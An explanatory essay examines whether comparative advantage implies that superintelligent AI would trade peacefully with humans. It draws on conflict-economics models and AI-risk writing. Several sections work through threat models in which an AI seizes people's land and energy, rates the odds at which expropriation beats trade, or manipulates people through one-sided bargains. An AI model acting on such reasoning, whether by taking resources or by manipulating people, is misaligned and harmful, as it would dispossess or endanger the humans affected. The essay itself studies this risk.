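# Gains from trade and gains from expropriation: what comparative advantage does and does not show

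## What comparative advantage proves and what it assumes

In economics, the principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people cite it as a reason to expect peace between humans and machines that outperform them at every task. They argue that both sides would gain from trade, so the machines would have no reason to attack.

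The European arrival in the Americas shows the trouble with that inference. Europeans could get richer by trading with the people who lived there or by taking their land. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task) would not leave Earth its sunlight. He writes that the inhabitants' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". Comparative advantage compares trading with having no dealings at all. Working out whether trading is more profitable than taking requires a separate comparison with different numbers.

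### The theorem

A party is in autarky when it trades with nobody and uses only what it produces. It has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make that good with fewer inputs than the other party. It has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods than the other party does to make one more unit. A party can have an absolute advantage in everything, but with two goods it can't have a comparative advantage in both. If it gives up less of the second good than the other party does to make a unit of the first, it must give up more of the first to make a unit of the second.

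Yudkowsky works through an example with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, alone | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but it still saves an hour by trading. It makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, and each ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs.

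The reason is easier to see per item. Freedonia needs 36 minutes to make a hot dog and 16 to make a bun, so it could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog. Sylvania needs 60 minutes and 40, so it could make only 1.5 buns. Sylvania is slower at making both, but it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs because it gives up fewer buns to make one. Suppose a hot dog sells for *p* buns. Freedonia saves 36 − 16*p* minutes on each hot dog it buys, and Sylvania saves 40*p* − 60 minutes by selling one instead of baking the buns itself. Both save time whenever *p* is between 1.5 and 2.25. At the example's price of two buns, Freedonia saves 4 minutes per hot dog and Sylvania saves 20.

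So if relative costs differ, there are prices at which both parties do better than in autarky, and neither does worse at any price both would freely accept.

The larger party sometimes does no better with trade than without it. *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff 2007), an encyclopedia article on the standard textbook version, describes what happens when one country is too small to supply all that the other wants. The price settles at the larger country's own opportunity cost, so the larger country neither gains nor loses from trade. If Freedonia were big enough, hot dogs would sell for 2.25 buns and it would save nothing by trading. This matters for AI because an AI economy could be much larger than the human one it trades with.

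### What the theorem takes for granted

The best-known early statement of comparative advantage is in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), by the English economist David Ricardo. In his example, a batch of cloth takes the labor of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, while a batch of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. If each country wants one batch of each good, they need 390 man-years in total without trade, but only 360 if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine.

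Ricardo added that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the English capital and labour moved to Portugal and made the cloth there, a point that people who cite him tend to leave out. On his figures, the move would bring the total down to 340 man-years. He thought it didn't happen because owners feared for capital they could not watch over, and because people dislike leaving home. Comparative advantage therefore determines who makes what only while the inputs stay put. Once they can move to whoever uses them best, absolute advantage determines this instead. Ricardo had willing investors in mind, but conquest can also move inputs.

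The modern textbook model includes less than his did. In Deardorff's account, two countries make two goods using only labour. Each country has a fixed supply of labour, which can move between industries but not across the border. In this model, Sylvania has workers but no fields, mines or power stations, so an army that drove the workers out would gain nothing. The model can't show that seizing resources is a bad deal, because it includes no resources that would stay useful once the workers had gone.

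The model also leaves out death. The online textbook from Saylor Academy lists each country's labour supply among the quantities set outside the model, which nobody inside it can change. No one in the model can therefore starve, kill or replace anyone else. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing".

The theorem also assumes that each party owns itself and can choose to be left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to his essay, points out that these rights are needed because "better off" in the theorem means better off than on one's own. The reply imagines a Mirror Universe in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The dictator should still assign the work according to comparative advantage, because that gets the most out of both populations. But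 whether the Portuguese benefit depends on what the dictator happens to want, and their alternative to obeying is death rather than the self-sufficiency available in the original model.

Yudkowsky says that comparative advantage didn't keep horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. The reply, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, accepts the outcome but gives another reason: horses never traded with their owners and could not opt out, so the theorem never applied to them. The reply's explanation seems better. A horse with its own pasture could have gone on eating grass however little its labour was worth, but horses had no pasture and no right to keep others off one.

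### Adding land and energy

The analysis changes when production uses an input that one party could take from the other. The post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example that uses energy instead of hours. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a cat video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules to get the hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

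The AI gains 10 joules from that trade, while the person has used up 10,000. The AI could do little with those joules if they were muscular effort, but if they came from the electricity grid or from sunlight on a field, it could have made 500 cat videos with them. In that case, taking the joules would give the AI a thousand times its gain from trade, before subtracting the energy needed to take them.

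A growing lead in ability widens that gap. Suppose Freedonia becomes ten times faster at making both hot dogs and buns. Gains from trade depend on the difference between the two parties' relative costs, which hasn't changed, so at a price of two buns Freedonia still gains the equivalent of a quarter of a bun on every hot dog it buys. But if its use of land also improves tenfold, each field it holds yields ten times as much, which makes the other side's land more valuable to it.

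Such inputs will probably stay scarce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) observes that AI can make software, design and automated manufacturing very cheap while land, location and energy connections remain fixed or slow to expand. Defenders of the comparative-advantage argument rely on the same fact. An article on the economics site Econlib argues that better software cannot remove the need for land, capital and electricity, and that rising demand will keep computing power scarce relative to human labour. The argument needs this premise because if AI labour were unlimited, handing a task to a human would free up nothing. But an AI that is short of electricity has a reason to want the electricity people are using, as well as a reason to hire them.

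When ownership is insecure, trade can leave a country worse off than autarky would. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade and insecure resources*, model rival countries that trade while disputing land, oil or water. Free trade can lead them to arm so heavily that, for one or all of them, the extra security costs exceed the gains from trade. They may still trade, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

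### What the stronger party can choose

Give Sylvania some land, and give Freedonia an army that Sylvania can't stop. Freedonia now has at least five options.

- It can leave Sylvania alone, which puts both in autarky.
- It can trade.
- It can seize the land and displace the people. It then has the land and loses whatever their labour would have added.
- It can seize the land and compel the people to work it, as the Mirror Universe dictator does. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that a conqueror sometimes takes both land and labour, and that where it can't command the labour, the conquered may die.
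- It can tax, leaving people in place with their land and taking part of what they produce, year after year.

The theorem ranks trading at or above leaving alone, but it does not rank the other three. Expropriation is taking another party's resources without consent or payment. The gains from it are what the taker ends up with, after all costs and risks, minus what it would have had in autarky. Gains from trade use the same autarky baseline, so the two can be compared, but knowing that one is positive does not show which is larger.

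Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the simplest version of the choice. A superintelligence that cares only about paperclips wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy a fixed quantity at the market price or steal it. Thompson ranks the payoffs as *S* > *E* > −*P*, where *S* is the superintelligence's payoff from unpunished theft, *E* from trade and −*P* from theft that humans punish. Unpunished theft ranks highest because the thief gets the zinc without paying for it. Thompson is optimistic that sanctions, rivals or a long time horizon will often restrain the stronger party. In his model, though, peace depends on those restraints because the gains from trade alone are not enough to prevent theft.

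Arrangements between free trade and outright seizure were already familiar in 1817. Adam Smith had argued that European countries hurt both their colonies and themselves by restricting colonial trade. In *On Colonial Trade*, a later chapter of the same book, Ricardo doubted that the restrictions hurt the mother countries. If England were a colony of France, and France made it pay a subsidy of 10 shillings on every quarter (a measure of grain) of corn it exported, a quarter that cost £4 would sell in France for £3 10s. The French would gain 5 shillings a quarter if they had been paying £3 15s before, and all 10 if they had been paying £4. Ricardo still held that free trade everywhere produces the most in total. But a coerced arrangement can shrink that total and still give the stronger party more than it would get under free trade.

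### Two baselines

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) distinguishes two points of comparison for "better off". The no-interaction baseline is what each party would have if the other did not exist, and the disagreement point is what each would have if bargaining failed. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, because that is what it gets if it refuses an offer.

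In the hot dog example, if Sylvania turns down Freedonia's terms, it goes back to 50 hours of work, just as if Freedonia weren't there. Now suppose that refusing means losing its best fields, so that supplying itself would take 70 hours. Freedonia can offer terms that leave Sylvania working 60 hours, and Sylvania will accept because 60 is better than 70. There is no fighting, and both governments prefer the deal to a fight, but Sylvania works ten hours more than it would if the two countries had never met.

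Mohseni also counts it as a loss for humans if bargaining fails and an AI, without going to war, outcompetes them for land, energy and materials.

### Three separate claims

Arguments that comparative advantage will keep people safe in a future with AI often combine three separate claims: that people will have work, that they will earn enough to live on, and that nobody will rob them.

The claim about work is the closest to what the theorem proves. If AI labour is limited and people can make something the AI or its owners want, some task will be worth leaving to people. As Mohseni puts it, comparative advantage means that humans add something to what the AI produces. The theorem does not determine how much they add.

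In the textbook model, having work also means earning a living. All income goes to labour, so, as Deardorff observes, whatever holds for welfare also holds for the real wage, and opening up to trade never lowers it. People who could feed themselves before trade can still do so afterwards. But that guarantee depends on self-sufficiency remaining possible. Growing food takes land and power, and if AI firms bid for the same land and power, the rent on a field can rise above anything a worker could earn from it. A tenant farmer who can no longer pay loses the option of self-sufficiency, even though the firms have only made ordinary purchases and expropriated nothing. An owner could refuse to sell, so it matters a great deal who holds the land at the start.

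Robbery is a separate issue from employment. The Portuguese under the Mirror Universe dictator all have jobs, and he robs them anyway. A retired person who lives on dividends has no job and has not been robbed, but her income lasts only as long as others respect her title to the shares. Relative production costs do not affect whether they do.

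## When taking pays more than trading

Whether a stronger party gains by robbing a weaker one depends on what the seized resources would yield, what the attempt would use up, how likely it is to succeed, and what happens if it fails. Ricardo's example includes none of these factors. With a number for each, seizure can be compared with trade using simple arithmetic.

### The missing comparison

Suppose the stronger party gets *V* in each period in autarky and *V* + *G* if it trades, where *G* is its gains from trade. If it tries to seize the other side's resources, it succeeds with probability *q* and gets *V* + *R* in every period afterwards. *R* is what the resources add after the expense of running and guarding them. It includes anything the stronger party can still get from the people who live there. If the attempt fails, the stronger party gets *F* in every period afterwards.

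The attempt also has a one-off cost, *C*, in weapons and damage. Setting that against a recurring income means spreading it over time with the discount factor *d*, which is the value today of one unit received a period from now. If *d* is 0.95, an income of 1 in every period starting now is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Paying 100 once is therefore as bad as paying 5 in every period. In general, the cost per period is (1 − *d*)*C*, and seizure beats trade when

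*q*(*V* + *R*) + (1 − *q*)*F* − (1 − *d*)*C* > *V* + *G*

If *V* = 100, *G* = 5, *R* = 40, *F* = 0, *C* = 100 and *d* = 0.95, trade brings in 105 a period and seizure brings in 140*q* − 5 on average. Seizure therefore brings in more than trade when *q* exceeds 110/140, or about 0.79. At a 90% chance of success, the gains from expropriation are 21 a period, compared with gains from trade of 5. At 70% they are −7, so the stronger party would do better to leave the other side alone, even without trade, than to attempt seizure.

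The table changes one number at a time.

| Change from the base case | Seizure pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Trade adds 30 instead of 5 | 0.96 |
| Trade adds nothing | 0.75 |
| Seized resources add 4 instead of 40 | never pays |
| Failure leaves 90 instead of 0 | 0.40 |
| The attempt costs 1,000 instead of 100 | never pays |
| *d* is 0.99 instead of 0.95 | 0.76 |

Comparative advantage shows only that *G* is not negative. In the base case, setting *G* to zero lowers the threshold for attack from 0.79 to 0.75, so trade does very little to deter one. The stronger party holds back mainly because failure would leave it with nothing. If failure left it with 90 a period, it would attack whenever its chance of success was above 40%.

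Trade does protect the weaker side when the trade is worth a lot. With *G* at 30, the stronger party needs to be 96% sure of winning before taking pays more than trading. A low *R* protects the weaker side even better. If the seized resources add only 4, even a certain win brings in only 99 a period, less than autarky. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests that rich countries are in roughly this position with each other, because most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Anyone who relies on trade to keep the peace therefore needs to show that *G* is large or *R* is small.

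The same post argues that a sufficiently efficient AI would rebel at almost any odds. It imagines a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day, an AI that could make 50,000 with the same energy, and a universe that lasts for one day. It concludes that the AI would try to take the energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. The post's own figures put the break-even chance closer to one in a thousand, because the AI would be giving up trade worth 50 videos for a chance at 50,000. Even that figure assumes that the AI would lose only the day's trade if it failed.

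An AI with something to lose would want much better odds. If *V* and *R* both grow tenfold from the base case while *G* and *C* do not change, the threshold falls only to 0.72, because the AI now loses 1,000 a period if it fails. An AI that owned nothing (*V* = 0) would attack if its chance of success were better than one in four. Greater capability is also likely to raise *q*, which probably matters more than its effect on *V* and *R*.

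The inequality compares only seizing now with trading forever, but a party whose odds are improving can trade now and seize later. At *q* = 0.6 trading is better, but if *q* later rises to 0.95, seizure will bring in 128 a period, compared with 105 from trade. Years of peaceful trade with an AI that was growing stronger would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do next.

### Arming and producing

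The inequality also takes *q* as given, but the odds depend on how heavily each side arms. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into contract, where people act with the consent of those affected, and war, where they act without it. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, complain that economists have since spent more than a century modelling contract and leaving out war. The main exception is a line of research that Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led from the late 1980s.

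Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the basic model. Each of two parties divides its resources between arms and something useful, which by tradition is butter. All the butter goes into a common pool, and the arms determine who gets it. A contest function converts the two stocks of arms into each side's chance of winning the pool. If the parties don't mind risk, it works equally well as each side's share. In the most common version, a side with arms *A* facing arms *B* gets

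*A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. A side with ten times the other's arms still loses one fight in eleven if *m* is 1, but only about one in 100,000 if *m* is 5.

Suppose *m* is 1, each side has 100 units of resources, and a unit makes either one unit of arms or one of butter. If both made only butter, each could have 100 units. But one unit of arms would win all the butter from an unarmed neighbour, so both sides arm. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own choice, each puts 50 units into arms and ends up with 50 units of butter. Half the potential output of butter is lost, even if the two sides never fight.

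If one side becomes four times as productive, it can make 400 units of butter to the other's 100. It gives up four units of butter for each unit of arms, while the other side gives up only one. So the more productive side arms less, making about 42 units of arms to the other's 83. It gets a third of the pool, or 83 units of butter, instead of the 400 it would have had if property were secure. The less productive side gets 167 instead of 100. Comparative advantage still operates here, but one of the two goods is weapons, and the less productive side has the comparative advantage in making them.

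This result doesn't necessarily favor people facing a very productive AI, because the model assumes that both sides are equally good at making arms. An AI that was four times better at making both weapons and butter would give up no more butter per weapon than its opponent, so it wouldn't have this reason to arm lightly. Even for human rivals, *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) warns against taking the result literally. The paper finds that it fits the nomads of Central Asia well, since they repeatedly conquered richer settled states, but that under more general assumptions about production, the less productive side isn't always the more powerful one.

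Arming also reduces the gains from trade. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add an option to their model. Instead of cooperating to make butter, which either side might seize, each side can make margarine alone, which is inferior but safe. With 100 units of resources each and *m* at 1, cooperating still leaves each side with 50 after arming. If margarine is worth 60% as much as butter, a side that works alone gets the equivalent of 60. Both therefore choose autarky, although secure exchange would give each 100.

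Insecurity can even reverse a country's comparative advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a country where land yields oil, workers make either butter or guns, and two groups fight over part of the land. Suppose people spend half their income on each good, land and labour are equally plentiful, and half the land is contested. Without trade, a unit of oil sells for 0.8 units of butter. It would sell for 1 if all the land were secure, but arming takes workers away from making butter, which makes butter more expensive. At a world price of 0.9, the country therefore exports oil, which it would import if its land were secure. A higher oil price also makes the land worth fighting harder over. With these numbers, opening up to trade leaves the country worse off at any world price between 0.8 and about 2.2.

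So *G* itself can be negative once people have to guard what they own.

### When peace can last without property rights

These models don't always end in an arms race. Skaperdas (1992) found in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* that conflict is not inevitable even when two parties meet only once and nobody enforces ownership.

Whether both sides stay unarmed depends on how much the first gun raises its maker's chance of winning. In the version above, it guarantees victory over an unarmed opponent. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a contest function in which the odds depend on the difference between the two stocks of arms, so the first gun may barely change them. With 100 units of resources on each side, 200 units of butter are at stake. Making one gun removes one unit of butter from the pool, so its maker loses half a unit on average. The gun is worth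 making only if it raises the maker's chance of winning by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Otherwise, both sides stay unarmed. This kind of peace is not necessarily fair, since Skaperdas found that one side can dominate the other even when they cooperate.

Peace can also last because fighting destroys what the parties are fighting over. In another model that Skaperdas and Vaidya present, two parties have a custom of splitting disputed income equally, whatever arms they hold. A party that armed against an unarmed neighbour would win everything that survived the fight. The custom can hold without arms on either side only if no more than half would survive, since otherwise a party would gain more by attacking than by splitting. If an AI could kill or displace people while leaving their land and power stations intact, well over half would survive and the custom would break down.

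Neighbours that do arm may still settle into a stable pattern of producing and fighting with no authority above them. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) found that this pattern lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above what the parties need to survive. Otherwise, the pattern gives way to disorder or a hierarchy.

Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, modelled groups whose members would each prefer that someone else did the work and found, contrary to Hirshleifer, that producing and fighting could continue side by side even when fighting was very decisive. Human armies have this free-rider problem, but copies of one AI that all wanted the same thing might not, which would put them closer to Hirshleifer's less stable case.

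Patience can discourage or encourage an attack. Thompson lists a long time horizon among the things that restrain a superintelligence, since it could lose many years of trade by attacking. But a patient party also cares more about being rid of a rival for good. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two parties that contest a resource once now and once in the future, and cannot make a binding promise to disarm. War destroys part of the resource in both periods, but the winner keeps all the rest and never has to arm again. With *m* at 1, parties that care about the future as much as the present go to war if more than 80% of the resource would survive. If the future matters only a tenth as much to them, they fight only if more than about 96% would survive. Patience makes war more likely in this model because one victory settles the contest permanently. That reasoning doesn't apply where a beaten rival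 can recover or others can retaliate for years.

### The jungle

In the most common contest model, even a much weaker side has some chance of winning. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, assume it has none. People are ranked by strength, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one at no cost. The stock of goods is fixed, and each person can consume only so much.

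The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything they can take. Under standard assumptions about preferences, there is exactly one such outcome. The strongest person has their favourite bundle of goods, the next strongest has the best of what is left, and so on down the ranking. If the goods are houses and each person can use only one, the weakest person gets the house left after everyone else has chosen.

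In terms of the inequality, *q* is 1 and *C* is 0, so taking yields more than trading whenever *R* is greater than *G*. With a fixed stock of goods, *R* can't be smaller than *G*, because anything the stronger party could buy it can also take without paying.

The jungle outcome is also efficient in the sense economists use when they praise markets, because no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. An arrangement can therefore be efficient even if it rests on robbery. In his closing comments, Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise. In lectures, he presents it as the first class at the "University of the Jungle" to show what economics students absorb when they learn the corresponding results about markets.

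The weak get something in this model only because the strong have limited appetites. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without those limits the strongest person would take everything. They defend the assumption by noting that people can physically consume only so much, which is reasonable for people but may not be for an AI whose goal has no upper limit. Their other simplifications favour the strong, since using force takes no resources and the weak can't form alliances.

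Even when the strongest person has limited appetites, the way they produce what they want can leave less for others. Piccione points out that they may be able to produce all they want in several ways and have no reason to pick the one that leaves the most for everyone else. An AI that could power itself equally well from desert or farmland would have no reason of its own to choose the desert.

An agent can also combine taking with trading. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025), the stronger of two agents can first use coercion and then trade voluntarily from the resulting position. It uses coercion as a threat to get better terms in the bargaining that follows, so it doesn't necessarily take what it would most like to consume.

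### Why a paperclip maximiser might not build an army

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that wants only to make paperclips in a "jungle" economy, where the strong can take from the weak. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything. Gans omits the proof as trivial, which it is, because the AI always gains by taking more and loses nothing by using force.

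He then assumes the AI starts with no power and pays for each increase. Taking from stronger people requires more power, so the AI keeps going as long as the next person up the ranking owns more than it costs to overpower them. For example, if people hold equal shares of 100 units and climbing a fraction *s* of the way up the ranking costs 40*s*², the AI climbs to the top and gains 60 after costs. If the cost is 80*s*² instead, the AI robs only the weakest five-eighths of the population, because overpowering anyone stronger would cost more than that person owns.

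The AI also has to take each step using resources it already has, so the first steps must require almost none. Gans notes that writers on the subject usually assume the AI begins by persuading people or trading services with them. Trade could therefore give the AI the resources it needs to take things later.

Gans's main result, however, is that a paperclip AI would choose not to gain power. This result rests on two further assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain power only by creating one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem with the new AI that people have with the paperclip AI. The new AI would have a different goal, would want more resources than its creator holds, and would be strong enough to take them. It would spend everything on accumulating power, and no paperclips would get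 made. A paperclip AI that understands this never switches the power-seeking AI on. It can safely create AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because they have no power to take its resources and won't create a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason.

Gans concludes that such AIs would get all their resources through voluntary trade, and so could not make humans worse off. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI's ordinary purchases could still raise land rents beyond what a tenant farmer can afford.

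The argument for restraint also has gaps. One gap is that an AI might be better than people at designing goals for other AIs, and could build a power-seeker that handed over the proceeds and then stopped. Gans replies that the power-seeker could never be certain its job was finished, and because switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep accumulating power just in case. This is plausible for a crudely specified goal, but less convincing as a permanent limit on a superintelligence, which would have strong reason to solve the problem and would be better able to solve it than the people who have failed.

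The more basic threat to his result, according to Gans, is that an AI might learn to fight while still wanting only paperclips. It would then need no separate power-seeking AI, and so would have none to fear. Its decision would again depend on whether power would bring in more than it takes to acquire. He says his paper can't settle whether an AI could keep its goals fixed while improving itself in this way.

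The result also depends on the AI starting out powerless. If people had already put it in charge of weapons or an electricity grid, it might be strong enough to take what it wanted without creating anything.

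## Arguments that stop at comparative advantage, and how common they are

Gans compares trade with force before he concludes that an AI would choose trade. A simpler argument omits that comparison. An AI that is better than people at everything still can't do everything at once, so it will still make sense to leave some work to people. This is a serious argument about jobs. Some writers have also used it to argue that people will be safe, but that conclusion requires a further premise, which they don't supply.

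### Why a better worker leaves work for others

The economics writer Noah Smith published a widely discussed version of the argument, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted it with clarifications two years later. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but argues that computing power will always be limited at any given moment, and that computing power being used for one job can't be used for another.

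In his example, a gigaflop of computing power could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth only $200. The same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so it makes more sense to leave the patient to the human doctor, who has no better use for the time.

Technologists often tell Smith that he fails to imagine how cheap computing will get. He answers that a society with that much AI would be very rich and would keep finding more valuable things to do with it. The cost of using AI for a minor task is what the AI could have earned elsewhere, which rises as the economy grows. Wages might rise too. If income per head reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

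Smith also points to a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall abruptly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. People still have a comparative advantage in something, so wages don't fall to zero, but people lose the premium their scarce skills used to earn.

Econlib makes the same case using the example of a weaver's apprentice in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master is twice as fast at everything, but winding yarn would take him away from the loom, so the apprentice winds the bobbins. The article accepts that wages could fall if computing became cheap enough. It cites a model by the economist Restrepo in which wages end up equal to the cost of the computing that could do the same work.

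The article replies that computing may be close to its limits. Transistor gates on today's chips sit about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, which the article takes to leave room for a 140-fold improvement. This isn't very reassuring, because chips are laid out in two dimensions, and a 140-fold shrink in each would fit about 20,000 times as many transistors into the same area. The article also reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Smaller transistors can't explain a fall that fast, so a limit on their size wouldn't necessarily prevent another. The article's better argument, which Smith also uses, is that cheaper computing creates new demand for computing.

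Having a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a worker customers at a decent price. A short personal post, *Comparative advantage of humans and AI*, asks whether a lawyer will still hire a human house painter when robot painters cost a dollar an hour. The painter still has a comparative advantage over the lawyer, but the lawyer can now use a robot instead. The post tentatively suggests that customers may prefer people for some services, such as teaching and therapy, but notes that this is less about comparative advantage than about selling a different product.

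In 2025 Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, released a small interactive tool that demonstrates comparative advantage. It divides work between ten people and ten AIs to maximize output. Even when the AIs are far better at everything, the people still have work, making furniture and crafts or providing therapy while the AIs do research.

A simplified calculation of the same kind shows how much depends on the number of AIs. Suppose each of ten AIs can do 1,000 units of research or make 10 chairs a day, while a person can do one unit of research or make one chair. An AI gives up 100 units of research for each chair and a person gives up one, so the people should make the chairs. If ten chairs a day are needed, ten people can make them and free one AI to do research. Research rises from 9,000 units a day to 10,000.

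An eleventh AI would also add 1,000 units. To anyone who cares only about research, the ten people are worth as much as one more AI, and if the land and electricity that support them could run two AIs, replacing them would raise research output. Krier's tool can't show this, because it takes the ten people and ten AIs as given. And if only the ten people use the chairs, removing the people would also remove the need for chairs, so research output wouldn't fall.

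### From jobs to safety

Smith argues that plentiful jobs are possible however good AI gets, and he complains that most people took this as a promise. In his account, comparative advantage protects wages when something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, as computing power does. Energy doesn't meet this condition because people need it too. If more energy were all it took to get more computing power, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI.

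That pressure could be strong. By Smith's own numbers, if the land and energy that keep the doctor going for an hour could run another gigaflop, they would produce $2,000 of engineering instead of a $200 appointment. He also gives real cases in which markets moved a vital resource away from the people living beside it. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, and households nearby sometimes run short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

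He has two reasons for thinking that AI won't go the same way. First, governments would probably tax AI or limit its energy use before they let their citizens starve. In the 2026 repost he goes further and calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and power. Second, chips are very hard to make. By a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have hardly changed. Something other than energy must therefore be limiting computing, and people don't compete with AI for clean rooms and lithography machines.

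Everything in Smith's account happens through buying and selling. He assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits, and one of his worries is that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of itself. He briefly imagines a few AI owners overthrowing governments with armies of robots and thinks it unlikely, but he doesn't suggest that comparative advantage would prevent it.

Other people have made that suggestion. One proposal on an online forum describes an AI whose only goal is to generate prime numbers. It needs chips and power stations, but looking after them would use computing that could otherwise go to finding primes. So it leaves the maintenance to people and, in exchange, cures their diseases and grows their food. The proposal's conclusion is that such an AI would always have a reason to avoid human extinction.

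It also requires that the AI's goal have no upper limit, since an AI that had finished its work could do the maintenance itself. This condition weakens the case for safety, because an AI that can always use more computing power can always use people's land and energy. Mohseni calls such goals insatiable and treats them as a reason to expect the AI to want what people have.

A reply to the proposal described two castaways on an island with exactly enough food for two. If both are human, neither has a reason to kill the other, and they do best by dividing up the work. If one is an alien that can split into two copies of itself, then once it is more productive than the human, it gains by killing the human and feeding the second copy. The proposer then asked whether the argument would hold for an AI that couldn't copy itself, or one for which a fight would be dangerous, and accepted that a highly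 capable superintelligence could probably wipe people out without much fear of the consequences. The argument needed premises like these, about copying and the danger of a fight, from the start.

### Objections since 2013 and before

Critics have been pointing out the missing comparison for well over a decade. In an online discussion of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a commenter argued that a clever AI would understand from comparative advantage that it could gain by trading with people. Another replied that the principle only shows why using an inefficient worker is better than ignoring one. If you can turn the worker into something more efficient using few resources, you have to compare trading with doing that. The first commenter agreed that comparative advantage would then be irrelevant. Someone else doubted that trade would be worthwhile, since a fast AI might use more resources requesting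 the work and waiting for slow humans to finish than doing the job itself.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes from its example of hamburgers and cat videos that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people who already have guarantees against being robbed, but that trade adds no security for people without those guarantees.

The objection reached the research literature in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that arguments from gains from trade assume an AGI would lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. In this version, the AI values trade but still eliminates its first partner, much as people clear a forest and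 the species in it to build homes for more people.

They also quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark explains, as Yudkowsky later did, that the wage at which every horse could have kept its job would not have paid for its feed.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a danger that is neither honest trade nor open theft. A much smarter AI could respect everybody's property rights and still talk people into one bad bargain after another, or sell them something addictive, until they had almost nothing left. Each deal would be voluntary, but the textbook guarantee that nobody loses by trading assumes that people know what is good for them, and a persuasive AI could make that assumption false.

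In the journal version of the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) discuss a different use of the same economics. The AI writer J. Storrs Hall had argued that a lone AGI would do better to do what it is good at and trade for the rest, like any other member of an economy, than to pour its resources into improving itself. Hall was arguing about how fast AI would improve, and his reasoning makes a sudden leap by a single machine less likely. But Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that once there is a community of AGIs, they can trade with one another, improve rapidly together and leave people behind. The AGIs would still gain from specialising, without needing people to trade with.

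Yudkowsky's 2024 essay mainly argues against the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that share of the energy if it left a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares asking for that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion. The fact that Arnault could easily afford this does not by itself give him a reason to pay.

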